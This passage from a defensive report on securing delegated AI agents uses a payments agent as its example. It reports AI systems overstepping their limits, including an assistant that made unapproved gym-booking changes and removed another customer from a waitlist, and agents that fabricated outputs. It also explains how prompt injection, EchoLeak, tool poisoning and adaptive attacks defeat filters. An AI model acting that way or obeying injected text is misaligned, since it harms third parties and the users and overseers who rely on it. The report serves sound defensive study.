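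T(e, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

Here reach(G) is the set of agents that a chain of delegations connects to a trusted starting point. The formula gives the agents that were connected before the withdrawal but not after it. These are those whose every chain to a trusted starting point included the withdrawn delegation.

A simpler method revokes the agent and everything below it. Liu, Yu and Jiang compared it with their own method in 500 runs of workflows built with LangGraph, a framework for connecting agents. In 320 withdrawals, the affected agent still had authority from another source. Their method kept all 320 agents working, while the simpler method shut them all down. Their method's result follows almost directly from the formula, so it mainly shows that the software implements the formula correctly. The shutdowns show how much disruption the simpler method can cause.

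Shared agents also appear outside the laboratory. Of 47 workflow graphs extracted from other developers' LangGraph applications, 31 had at least one agent or step with more than one parent.

Leaving too much authority in place is the more dangerous mistake. A method that revoked agents only within one organisation failed in all 880 test cases where some of the affected agents belonged to another. Withdrawing several delegations at once can cause a subtler error. If the company withdraws both the payments agent's and the purchasing agent's delegations, the delivery agent should stop. But a system that considers each withdrawal separately finds another valid route each time and leaves the delivery agent running. In randomly generated graphs, this shortcut missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases. VERA considers the withdrawals together, but it assumes that any one valid route is enough,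 so it doesn't suit actions that need two approvals. It also doesn't notify the services that need to know about a withdrawal.

Even a correct and prompt revocation may not stop work already under way. If the payments agent has put a task in another system's queue, that system may carry it out without checking the token again. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, add a barrier at each service to refuse actions that arrive after their authority has been revoked. In their tests, the service still accepted a scheduled action after cancellation alone or central revocation alone, but refused it once the barrier was in place. The test suite has only 17 scenarios, and the method can't certify that work has stopped at an outside service that offers no barrier, expiry or reliable status report.

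#### Cryptographic proof of authorization

*Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) proposes that an agent prove that a specific request satisfies a policy. The agent would use a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the checker that a statement is true without revealing the private facts behind it. For example, the payments agent might prove that a draft is within its spending limit without disclosing the limit to the supplier's bank.

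In 20 runs of their prototype, generating a proof took 352 milliseconds on average and checking it took 309. Both times include starting the program, so a permanently running service would probably be faster. The delay would be tolerable for one payment but would add up if the agent had to prove every tool call. The prototype also handles only policies that a developer has built into the proof system.

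The researchers state the shrinking rule as scopeₖ ⊆ scopeₖ₋₁, but they leave it out of their formal model and tested no delegation chains. The proof covers only the request the agent committed to, and the agent's software may later carry out a different action. For now, the method is hard to justify within one company, because the company's authorization server can inspect the relevant facts itself and sign an ordinary token.

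The payments company can enforce the shrinking rule for its own agents without waiting for any of these proposals. Its authorization server handles every exchange, so it can compare each new scope with the previous one and keep a record. The rule is harder to enforce when a chain crosses into a supplier's systems, because no single server handles every exchange. The signed chains in the IETF drafts would be most useful there.

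### NIST's agent identity project

In NIST's February 2026 concept paper, Booth and colleagues ask how to handle delegation when an agent acts on someone's behalf, and how an agent can prove its authority to perform a specific action. They also ask how to link an agent's identity to a person's when that person has to approve something, and how to trace an action back to that approval so that nobody can later deny it.

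Another of their questions is about information that an agent combines from several sources. The payments agent might read a supplier's prices in one system and its bank details in another. The manager may be allowed to see each separately but not the two together. Checking each request against the manager's rights, as token exchange does, wouldn't detect the combination.

The paper proposes a project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which builds example systems from commercial products and publishes guides to them. Besides OAuth, MCP and SPIFFE, NIST is considering SCIM, a standard for creating and removing accounts across systems, which could help with forgotten agents. It is also considering Next Generation Access Control, which represents access policies as a graph, much as Ibrahim and Li do. The first phase would cover agents inside organisations but not external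 agents from untrusted sources, so it would help the payments company with its delivery agent but not with an unknown supplier's agent.

The comment period ran from 5 February to 2 April. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a conference session on 10 November, reports that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. Galluzzo, one of the paper's authors, said the feedback had shaped the project, which he still described as planned. The number of responses shows strong interest, but it doesn't show that respondents agreed on any of the answers.

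NIST's work on agents includes the identity project, the AI Agent Standards Initiative and a separate request for information about agent security. Since February, NIST has also published the incident response practices and the draft taxonomy of attacks described earlier, though neither is a guide to delegation.

Booth and colleagues also want to track where an agent's prompts and data come from, so that access policies can use this information. None of the tokens above contains it. If a malicious invoice leads the payments agent to draft a payment, the token will correctly show that the agent is acting for the accounts manager, although the manager never asked for that payment.

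## Trust boundaries: when data an agent reads becomes an instruction

A malicious invoice can lead to a draft payment in the accounts manager's name because text from outside the company crosses a trust boundary unchecked. A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass between parts of a system that its owner trusts to different degrees. For example, a web shop lets anyone type into its search box but makes sure that nothing they type there can change a price.

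### The payments agent's boundaries

The company trusts the accounts manager to set the agent's task, within the manager's own permissions. It can't trust messages in the mailbox the same way, because any outsider can send one. An invoice may supply an amount, an order number and a due date, but it shouldn't change the agent's task.

Another boundary lies between the model and the program that runs it. The model only requests tool calls, and the program should check each request before carrying it out, because the model may have just read a fraudster's text. Tool results also cross a boundary when they return to the model. The company's employees enter the records in the order database, but an outside tool for reading invoices can return whatever its operator chooses. Messages from other agents need checking too, since those agents have also read outside material.

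Kim and colleagues place agents on a scale of input trust, from those that read no external data, through those that read only sources chosen in advance, to those that read anything. The payments agent is near the last group. The company could move it towards the middle of the scale by accepting invoices only through a website where approved suppliers log in. This would inconvenience some suppliers, but strangers could no longer send text to the model.

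### Instructions and data in one stream

On each turn, the model receives the company's instructions, the manager's request, the tool descriptions and the invoice as a single sequence of tokens. Developers add markers where each part begins and train models to prioritize the company's instructions over text returned by tools. But the markers are tokens in the same sequence, and the model calculates its next token from the whole sequence. Training can make the model very likely to follow this priority, but does not guarantee that it will.

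An invoice is itself a request to pay a certain amount into a certain account by a certain date, and the agent is supposed to act on it. The model therefore can't ignore everything in an invoice that reads like a request. It has to judge which requests belong there, and a fraudster will try to write one that seems to. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found that many successful attacks were not obviously harmful, and that a common technique was to present the malicious step as a routine requirement of the user's own task.

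### From the mailbox to an attempted payment

Suppose a fraudster sends the company an invoice with hidden instructions to pay a new account. Each step offers a chance to stop it:

1. The email arrives. The mail system can check that the sender's domain is genuine and that the address belongs to an approved supplier. This doesn't help if the fraudster has broken into a real supplier's account.
2. The agent's software extracts the text of the attachment, including any that is too small or pale for a person to notice. A filter can search it for embedded instructions before the model reads it.
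3. The model reads the text. If its training holds, it ignores the instructions and carries on matching the invoice to an order.
4. If the model follows them, it requests a draft payment to the fraudster's account. The program around the model can compare the account number with the supplier's bank details on file and refuse a mismatch.
5. The request reaches the payment system. The agent's token lets it create drafts but not release them, so no money moves yet.
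6. The accounts manager reviews the draft and can phone the supplier, using a number already on file and not the one on the invoice.

The filter and the model's training both rely on a model's judgement, which a cleverly worded invoice may defeat. The account check and the token's limits are ordinary software, so their results don't depend on how the fraudster words the invoice. Permission limits like these provide a second line of defence when the model fails.

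The manager's review is weaker than it looks, because the agent writes the one-line explanation for each draft. If instructions in the invoice have hijacked the agent, that explanation may be written to mislead the manager. The review screen should therefore take the bank details and their history directly from the supplier records.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their email and documents. Aim Labs, the research team of the security company Aim Security, disclosed it in June 2025. An outsider could exploit it by sending an employee an email. When the employee later asked Copilot a related question, its search could bring that email into the model's input alongside internal documents. Text in the email led the model to put internal information into a web address in its answer. The employee's browser contacted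 that address to load an image, which sent the information to the outsider without the employee clicking on anything.

Microsoft already had a filter for injected instructions and restrictions on outside links, but the researchers got around both. The company fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it knew of no affected customers. EchoLeak shows that such an attack could work against a widely used product, but not that criminals carried one out.

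The attack could send data out of the company without an email tool, because the browser that displayed Copilot's answer treated a web address composed under an outsider's influence as safe to contact. A list of Copilot's tools might not have revealed this risk, which lay at the boundary between the model's answer and the browser.

### The confused deputy

The outsider in the EchoLeak attack had no access to the internal documents, but Copilot did. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when it is tricked into using its rights for a caller who lacks them. Norm Hardy described the problem in 1988 with the example of a compiler that was allowed to write to a protected billing file. Users could choose where the compiler saved its output, so a user with no right to change the billing file could make the compiler overwrite it by giving that file's name.

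The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors give a similar example of an agent that installs software patches and can write almost anywhere on company devices. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to install a patch and delete the firewall logs. The agent does both because its own permissions allow it.

They use the term itself for the procurement scenario described earlier, in which an attacker compromises a minor tool and ends up changing contracts and approving payments. The attacker uses carefully worded requests, rather than a stolen key, to get the procurement agent to do things that an ordinary user could not.

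The traditional remedy is to check the caller's rights as well as the deputy's, which delegation tokens make possible. If the patching agent had to present a token issued for the employee who made the request, the log server could refuse because that employee isn't allowed to delete logs. But this doesn't stop the malicious invoice, because the payments agent's token correctly names the accounts manager, who is allowed to create drafts. To refuse the payment, the company's software would need a record that the account number came from an outsider's email.

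### Misleading tool descriptions

An agent chooses tools by reading their descriptions, which are in the same text stream as the rest of its input. An attacker can hide instructions in a tool's name or description, which Kim and colleagues call tool poisoning. The model reads the descriptions on every run, so a poisoned one can affect the agent even when no invoice is malicious.

A tool's description can also mislead an agent without containing any instruction. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors warn that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often. If the payments agent could use two invoice readers, it might choose the one with the more flattering description and send it every supplier's bank details. Attackers can also publish a malicious tool under a name similar to a legitimate one's. The agencies recommend a fixed list of approved tools and versions,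 with descriptions in a standard format that avoids persuasive language. The company then decides which tools the agent can choose from, but it must review each new version.

### Agents that trust one another

In the procurement scenario, other agents gradually came to rely on the procurement agent's output, which extends the confused deputy problem along a chain of agents. Suppose the procurement agent reads false order details on a supplier's web page and tells the payments agent that the order is confirmed. A mutual TLS connection proves that the message came from the real procurement agent, but it doesn't show where that agent got the information. The payments agent would have treated the same text with suspicion in an email, but now receives it as confirmation from an agent it relies on.

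This can also happen without an attacker. In another of the agencies' scenarios, agents under strain make up outputs, and agents further along the chain accept them as true.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of how readily models follow other agents. An agent with a browsing task could reach a simulated message board that contained instructions to disclose private information or approve improper access. GPT-5.6 Sol, the older model, engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. GPT-6 Astra engaged with it in 27% and followed the instructions in none. OpenAI repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so the older model's rate in ordinary use is probably much lower. The messages came from strangers, and a compromised colleague is harder to resist because an agent has more reason to believe a colleague it works with every day.

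A safer rule is to trust an agent's output no more than the least trusted thing it has read. Kenneth Biba proposed a rule of this kind for ordinary computer systems in the 1970s. Applied strictly, the rule would make nearly every useful agent's output untrusted, because nearly all of them read something from outside. The payments agent can avoid this problem by looking up the order in the database itself instead of relying on what the purchasing agent reports, provided the purchasing agent can't write to that database unchecked.

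### How often prompt injection succeeds

Models have become much better at resisting injected instructions. One widely used benchmark comes from Gray Swan, a company that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. Gray Swan built it with government institutes in the UK and US and with model developers, using attacks that people had devised in public competitions. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that attackers succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with 15. With 15 attempts, they succeeded 9.2% of the time against the most resistant of the other developers' models in the comparison, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most of them. On a nearly identical set of attacks, OpenAI reports a 15-attempt success rate of 8.5% against GPT-6 Astra, down from 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

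The number of attempts matters because a fraudster can send as many invoices as they like. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

P(k) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

In OpenAI's own tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections, so p is 0.21%, and the formula gives a 34% chance that at least one of 200 attempts succeeds. Real figures tend to be lower because attacks almost always fail in some scenarios and succeed more easily in others. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a success rate of 4.7% for one attempt against that model and 63% for 100 attempts, compared with the 99% the formula would predict.

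These benchmark results also depend on which attacks are in the set. When Claude Opus 5 came out, its attack success rate with 15 attempts was 2.0%, according to The Decoder. In Anthropic's September card, the same model's rate was 4.8%, after Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks. Changes in the test setup may explain some of the difference, but newer attacks probably explain much of it.

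Adaptive tests are harder because the attacker learns from failures. Anthropic reports several tests of Fable 5.1 with and without added safeguards. In the coding and graphical interface tests, the safeguard is a filter that inspects tool results before the model acts on them. The browser test adds a second filter that can block dangerous tool calls.

| Test of Fable 5.1 | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts without safeguards | With safeguards | Scenarios broken despite safeguards |
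|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, older attacker | 200 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Graphical interface | 200 | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Web browser, attacks prepared on an older model | 10 | 2.64% | 0% | 0 of 110 |

The attacker in the coding tests had trained on the same scenarios, an advantage that real attackers usually lack. The rates were also high because a separate safeguard against misuse for hacking passed many of the coding requests to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model. All the stronger attacker's successes without the injection filter came from Opus 4.8's replies. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. A company that rents a model therefore needs to know which model answers its requests, since one safeguard can undo the benefit of another.

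Results for one kind of work don't carry over to another. VentureBeat reports that in February 2026, no attack on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 200 attempts in coding, but attackers had a 78.6% chance of a breach within 200 attempts on a graphical interface. By September the pattern had reversed, with Fable 5.1 resisting attacks far better on graphical interfaces than in coding. The payments agent, which reads mail and calls tools, most resembles the tool use part of Gray Swan's benchmark, where no attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded within 15 attempts. That is reassuring, but those attacks did not adapt to the model's responses, and Anthropic's card gives no results for adaptive attacks on tool use.

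Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026) reports prompt injection results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 in every test. It also warns that the newer model is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. The 2026 figures don't contradict this, although the better models are now much harder to attack successfully.

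### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences. Most targeted prompt injection, and the rest dealt mainly with jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get a model to produce harmful material. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The team argued that those papers had used fixed lists of old attacks, or automated methods not designed with the defence in mind.

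Their automated attackers repeatedly proposed attacks, scored the results and revised the most promising attempts. The team also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. Attackers succeeded over 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences.

| Kind of defence | How it works | Result against adaptive attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Marks trusted text, or repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% success for two injection defences, compared with as little as 1% for fixed attacks |
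| Training | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% for one defence, compared with a reported 2% |
| Filtering | A separate model flags suspicious text | Over 90% for three filters and 71% for a fourth |
| Secret tests | Checks the input with a hidden task, or runs the model twice and compares its actions | 76% for one defence when the attacker didn't know how it worked, and 95% when the attacker did |

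People were still better attackers than the automated methods. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

These attackers had advantages that a fraudster who emails invoices would lack. They had ample computing power, and when attacking filters they could see the filter's confidence score for each attempt. A fraudster usually gets no reply from the payments agent. But many companies use the same models and commercial filters, so a fraudster can rent them and test attacks privately before emailing an invoice. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks, as long as other defences back them up.

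Later work still treats adaptive attacks as a problem. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (November 2026) cites another team that got past all eight injection defences it tested. The study also notes that few researchers have tested defences for web browsing agents against adaptive attacks. In its own tests, attackers used deceptive pop-ups and had up to ten rounds to refine them against each defence.

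### CaMeL: separating the planner from the reader

All 12 of those defences try to help a model recognise malicious text. Another approach is to design the agent so that outsiders' text can't choose its actions, whether or not a model recognises it as malicious. The best-known example is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It uses two models and an interpreter, an ordinary program that carries out the plan. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension, gives a clear account of the procedure. In the payments agent it would run as follows:

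1. The manager asks the agent to match the morning's invoices and draft payments. The planner, a model that sees this request but none of the mail, writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. The interpreter starts to run the plan and fetches the first invoice.
3. It passes the invoice to the reader, a second model with no access to tools. The reader extracts the supplier's name, the order number and the amount.
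4. The interpreter stores each value with a tag that records where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before every tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, which is a small function that the company or its developer has written. The policy examines the requested call, the values in it and their tags, then allows or denies the call.

Hidden instructions in the invoice can still make the reader return a wrong value, such as the fraudster's account number, but the reader can't call a tool or send instructions to the planner. A policy could require account numbers to come from the company's supplier records. The interpreter would then deny the payment because the number is tagged as coming from an email. The delegation token didn't include this information about the number's source.

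Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with planted attacks. CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. It also used nearly three times as many tokens. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL eliminated nearly all the benchmark's injection attacks. For payments, that seems a good trade-off, since the extra tokens for an invoice would normally cost far less than one fraudulent transfer.

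The benchmark may understate how much flexibility a company would lose. The original agent handled the €4,200 invoice by deciding midway to search older mail. CaMeL's planner isn't given the invoice, so it would have to include that search in the plan from the start. An invoice with an unforeseen problem would go back to a person.

CaMeL also doesn't guarantee that the values are true. If the invoice states a false amount and the policy accepts amounts from email, the draft will contain the false amount. Someone has to write policies that cover such cases, and a policy that is too strict will block legitimate payments or keep asking the manager for approval.

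*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) compares CaMeL with sandboxing, which means running an agent in an environment that limits its connections. If the sandbox lets the agent send email, an injected instruction can still make it send confidential data in a plausible message. CaMeL can check whether the data in that message may go to that recipient. The paper also criticises CaMeL's use of Python for plans, because several of its features make it hard to prove in advance how information will flow, and proposes a simpler language with bounded loops and explicit conditions.

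The original CaMeL applies its policies one call at a time, so it may deny the fifth call after the first four have changed something. *CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events, to verify a plan before it runs. It also covers liveness, meaning that a required event eventually happens. A company could use such rules to require that every draft payment come after a check of the supplier record, and that every rejected invoice eventually reach a person.

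Companies can adopt a simpler version of this separation without CaMeL. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors recommend separate roles such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator", with clear boundaries between them. The separation protects the payments agent only if the reader passes it fixed fields, such as a number and a date. If the reader passes a free-text summary, the summary can include the injected instruction.

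### Willison's three conditions and Meta's Rule of Two

CaMeL takes considerable engineering, but a team can apply a design rule before it builds anything. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", says an agent is dangerous when it has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. An attacker can then plant instructions in that content that make the agent find private data and send it out. Removing any one of the three conditions prevents the theft.

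Copilot met all three conditions in the EchoLeak attack, with the automatically loaded image as its outside connection. The payments agent clearly meets the first two. If it can only read mail, read orders and create drafts, it doesn't obviously meet the third, so it might pass Willison's test. But the three conditions describe only data theft, and a fraudster could still get the agent to draft a false payment.

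Meta's *Agents Rule of Two*, from October 2025, widens the third condition to include any change to a system. Under the rule, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within one session:

- It processes untrusted inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It changes something or communicates externally.

An agent that needs all three shouldn't operate without supervision, such as human approval. The payments agent has all three, because creating a draft changes the payment system, but the manager's review keeps it within the rule. Letting the agent release payments under €5,000 without review would break the rule unless another reliable check replaced the manager's. Comparing each account number with the supplier records would be a good start, although it wouldn't catch a false invoice from a real supplier.

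Willison welcomed Meta's rule but objected that two properties can be enough to cause harm. An agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do damage without seeing any private data, for example by deleting files. Meta's diagram originally labelled such pairs "safe", and the company changed this to "lower risk" after his criticism.

A more practical objection is that most agents worth paying for have all three properties. The rule then sends every case to a person, who may start approving drafts without reading them after seeing so many in a day. Developers could add that the rule treats all models alike, although some now resist nearly every known attack. That argument is reasonable for an agent that sorts meeting requests but much weaker for one that makes payments, because a single successful attack may earn a fraudster enough to make up for hundreds of failures. The best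 published results for tool use also come from tests with fixed attacks, which do not adapt to the model.

The rule also applies to one session at a time, but agents can carry text between sessions. If the payments agent saves a false note about a supplier's bank account, a later session that reads no mail will still start with an outsider's text in its memory. Splitting the agent into smaller ones creates the same problem. One could read the mail, another could look up private records and a third could create drafts, and each would satisfy the rule on its own. But if they trust the free text they pass to one another, the fraudster can attack the group in much the same way as the single agent. The company therefore has to count the three properties across all the sessions and agents that share memory or messages.

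## Excessive permissions and how to limit them

No matter how a fraudster hijacks the payments agent, the damage depends on what the agent has permission to do. Many agents have more permissions than their work requires. According to Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, companies usually give an agent a fixed set of credentials during setup, covering every tool its role might need for any task.

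### Rights granted, used and needed

Let G be the set of rights an agent holds, U the rights it has used, and N the rights its task needs. Its excess permission is G \ N, meaning the rights in G that are not in N. Suppose the payments company was generous when it set up its agent and granted all six of the rights below. After a month, an administrator might find this:

| Right in G | Used? | Needed? |
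|---|---|---|
| Read new invoices | Yes | Yes |
| Search suppliers' older mail | No | Yes, when an invoice has no order number |
| Read the manager's other mail | Yes | No |
| Read orders | Yes | Yes |
| Create draft payments | Yes | Yes |
| Release payments | No | No |

The excess permissions are reading the manager's other mail and releasing payments. An administrator can get G from the settings and U from the logs, but no system records N, and U is not a reliable substitute for it. Here, removing whatever the agent hasn't used lately would take away the search of older mail, which the agent will need for the next invoice without an order number, and would still let the agent read the manager's other mail.

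A single permission can also be too broad. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies least privilege at five levels: which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs the chosen tool, which values the agent may put into the call, how much data comes back, and what a sub-agent receives. The payments agent needs to create drafts, but not for every amount and account. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) points out that an ordinary OAuth scope can allow an agent to make transfers, but can't limit it to transferring $100 to Bob.

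### Why need is hard to state

The payments agent could confirm a delivery by searching older mail or by checking the warehouse's records. Permission to do either is enough, and neither permission includes the other, so the task has two minimal sets of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examines this problem in published catalogues of permissions. In such cases, the company has to decide which set would do less harm if something went wrong.

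N also depends on the agent's plan, which may not exist yet when the administrator grants the rights. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) points out that different plans for the same goal can disclose different information. For example, an agent needs permission to share records with a hosted service if it processes them there, but not if it processes them locally.

Tests of whether agents respect least privilege tend to leave out the hard cases. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* notes that the ToolPrivBench benchmark discards scenarios where it is unclear which tool has more privilege. A good score shows that an agent can pick the less privileged tool when the difference is obvious.

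The permissions an agent needs also change over time. The payments agent needs to read an invoice at 9:05 and create a draft at 9:06. If it keeps both permissions all day, every call it makes may be permitted, but for most of the day it holds permissions it isn't using. *CreepScope* (2026) measures the access an agent still has after it has finished using it. The paper therefore treats authorizing each call and least privilege over an agent's lifetime as separate properties.

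### The gym-booking case

On 10 August 2026, ABC News reported that an AI assistant had made unapproved changes in an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period. It had also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't reverse this. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) responded the next day, linking the incident to specification gaming, in which an agent finds a shortcut that technically achieves the goal but conflicts with what the user wanted.

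Booking a class for one person does not require permission to remove someone else from a list, so that permission was excessive. The assistant could have had it without anyone granting it on purpose. ASD's notice leaves open whether the assistant exploited a flaw or used an ordinary function, but either way the booking system accepted the change. An administrator therefore has to test what a system accepts, as well as read its settings, to find out what G contains.

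Least privilege removes only excess permissions, so an agent can still misuse the ones it needs. Suppose the assistant had instead cancelled one of the user's own classes to make room for the new one. Least privilege would not have prevented this, because the assistant needs the right to change the user's bookings. Likewise, the payments agent could still draft a payment to a fraudster, because creating drafts is its job. To limit misuse, a company needs narrower conditions on how the agent uses a right, a way to undo its actions, or a person who checks them.

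ASD advises individuals to review what their agents do, particularly where other people or third-party services are involved. That is sensible, but the gym can do more than its members, because its system can block any member's assistant from changing another customer's entry.

### How often agents exceed their scope

*65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports the most quoted figure for 2026, which comes from a survey of 202 IT and security leaders. The research firm Enterprise Management Associates ran the survey and prepared the report for Cequence Security, which sells protection for APIs and agents. All respondents worked at organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were deploying or evaluating agents.

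According to TechInformed, the question was about agents that had acted outside their "intended scope or authorized access". The 65% combines 29% who reported a measurable impact with 36% who reported a near miss that somebody caught. It also doesn't separate excessive permissions from misuse of legitimate ones, because an agent can leave its intended scope while using only permissions it properly holds. With 202 respondents, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points even if EMA had drawn them at random.

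The same survey found that 94% of respondents were very or somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% gave new agents just the access their task required. Another 38% gave them broad standing access with periodic reviews. The confidence is hard to reconcile with these practices, even though the 94% includes respondents who were only somewhat confident.

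EMA's survey doesn't show how many agent pilots stopped, although *New Cequence & EMA Research*, from its sponsor Cequence Security, states that 31% have been paused, discontinued or abandoned. According to TechInformed, EMA asked respondents what happened to most of the pilots that never reached production, so the 31% is a share of respondents.

The survey of 1,100 decision-makers that Zorz describes is larger. Lagonsin (2026), in *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*, reports that Illumio published it and that it covered ten markets. Illumio sells software that restricts connections between systems, so it benefits if companies worry about what agents can reach. The survey's main finding is that 76% had at least one "AI-related security issue or warning sign" in a year. The most common item, at 35%, was a recommendation that would have created a risk if somebody had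 followed it, which doesn't involve a breach of permissions.

Two other surveys used even broader wording. Campus Technology's *Unexpected AI Agent Activity Reported by Nearly Half of Organizations* (2026) covers one by Salt Security, an API security company. The news agency AAP reported the results of the other, by Economist Enterprise with support from Rubrik, a data recovery company.

| Survey | Respondents | What counted | Share |
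|---|---|---|---|
| Economist Enterprise | Over 800 business decision-makers with live agents | A "disruptive agent-related incident" | 98% |
| Illumio | 1,100 IT and security decision-makers | Any AI security issue or warning sign | 76% |
| EMA | 202 IT and security leaders | Action outside scope or authorized access, including near misses | 65% |
| Salt Security | Security and technology professionals | Confirmed or suspected unintended, unexpected or unauthorized action | Nearly half |
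| EMA | As above | Action outside scope with measurable impact | 29% |
| Illumio | As above | AI connected to systems without security approval | 26% |
| Illumio | As above | AI reached data it should not have | 24% |
| Illumio | As above | AI produced or triggered an unauthorised action | 24% |

The surveys also cover different populations, but their wording probably explains most of the spread. The narrower questions produce fairly similar figures, between a quarter and a third of organisations. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey, only 8% said their agents never exceed their intended permissions. "Never" is a strict standard, and the other 92% may include people who didn't know, so this result may be less alarming than it looks.

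Companies have not made permissions a priority. In Illumio's survey, 69% agreed that limiting what AI can access matters more than trying to predict every threat, but only 25% named explicitly defining permitted actions as one of their two main controls. *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* (Poireault, 2026) reports a study by the software company Syskit in which 43% of organisations with agents in Microsoft 365 had completed a permission review.

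### A blast-radius sum

An agent's blast radius is the most damage it could do with the rights it holds if somebody compromised it or it made a mistake. For payments, a company can estimate it by multiplying three numbers:

E = r × t × m

Here r is the number of payments per hour that the payment system accepts from the agent, t is the time in hours until somebody notices and stops it, and m is the largest payment the agent can make without approval. The figures below are invented, for a company that lets the agent release payments itself.

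| | Wide limits | Narrow limits |
|---|---|---|
| Payments per hour (r) | 200 | 20 |
| Hours to detection (t) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Largest payment without approval (m) | €5,000 | €1,000 |
| Payments before detection | 100 | 10 |
| Exposure (E) | €500,000 | €10,000 |

The lower rate reduces the exposure tenfold and the approval threshold reduces it fivefold. Neither reduction depends on the model, but the calculation holds only if the payment system enforces both limits and the accounts manager rejects every fraudulent payment above €1,000.

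Thirty minutes is optimistic. In EMA's survey, 32% said they could detect and contain an out-of-scope action automatically within minutes, while 55% said they needed hours and manual work. *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a survey of 600 security chiefs by the security company Trellix, in which detection and response took 15 hours on average. At 15 hours, the exposure would be €15 million with the wide limits and €300,000 with the narrow ones.

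If the payment system caps the agent's total payments at €20,000 a day, the company can lose at most €20,000 on the first day, even if nobody notices the problem until evening. Narrow limits can also block legitimate payments. At 20 payments an hour, the agent can pay 160 invoices in an eight-hour day, and a company with more invoices would have to pay the rest another way.

The result is an upper limit on the loss. The actual loss could be lower because the bank might block some payments or recover the money. The result leaves out harm that is hard to price, such as leaked email.

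### Rights that expire and checks at every call

The simplest way to shrink G is to let rights expire. If the agent's right to release payments expired ten minutes after a hijacking, the exposure under the wide limits would be about €167,000, even if nobody noticed. That is still 33 fraudulent payments, so expiry works best with a rate limit. Expiry also fails if the agent's software renews the right automatically, so each renewal should depend on something outside the agent, such as the manager starting a new run.

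Another weakness is that many systems don't check permissions each time an agent acts. Many agent frameworks, the software kits developers use to build agents, control only which tools an agent can call. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited several and found that, by default, they don't check whether a particular call is allowed. Once an agent has a payment tool, for example, the framework doesn't check whether it may make a specific payment. The paper adds a control that blocks a call unless it passes such a check. According to TechInformed, only 34% of respondents to the EMA survey checked authorization each time an agent tried to act. About 38% reviewed their policies periodically instead, and 21% let agents keep whatever permissions they had been assigned.

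Checking each call requires a rule about which values it may contain. An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets a scope include a payee and an amount. *Beyond OAuth* objects that every call would need its own scope, and the user would have to confirm every step. The paper proposes working out the permitted operations from the user's request, signing them, and sending them to services. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* replies that a request can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated prompt could contain requests for more than the user intended.

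### Progent: rules over tool calls

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, put an ordinary program between the agent and its tools. It enforces a policy, which is a list of rules about tool names and the values in each call:

1. A language model reads the user's task and writes an initial policy.
2. The program compares each tool call with the rules and blocks any call that matches none of them.
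3. When a tool returns new information, the language model may propose an updated policy.
4. A solver, which is a program that settles questions of logic, compares the two policies. If the new one allows nothing that the old one didn't, it takes effect at once. Otherwise somebody has to approve it.

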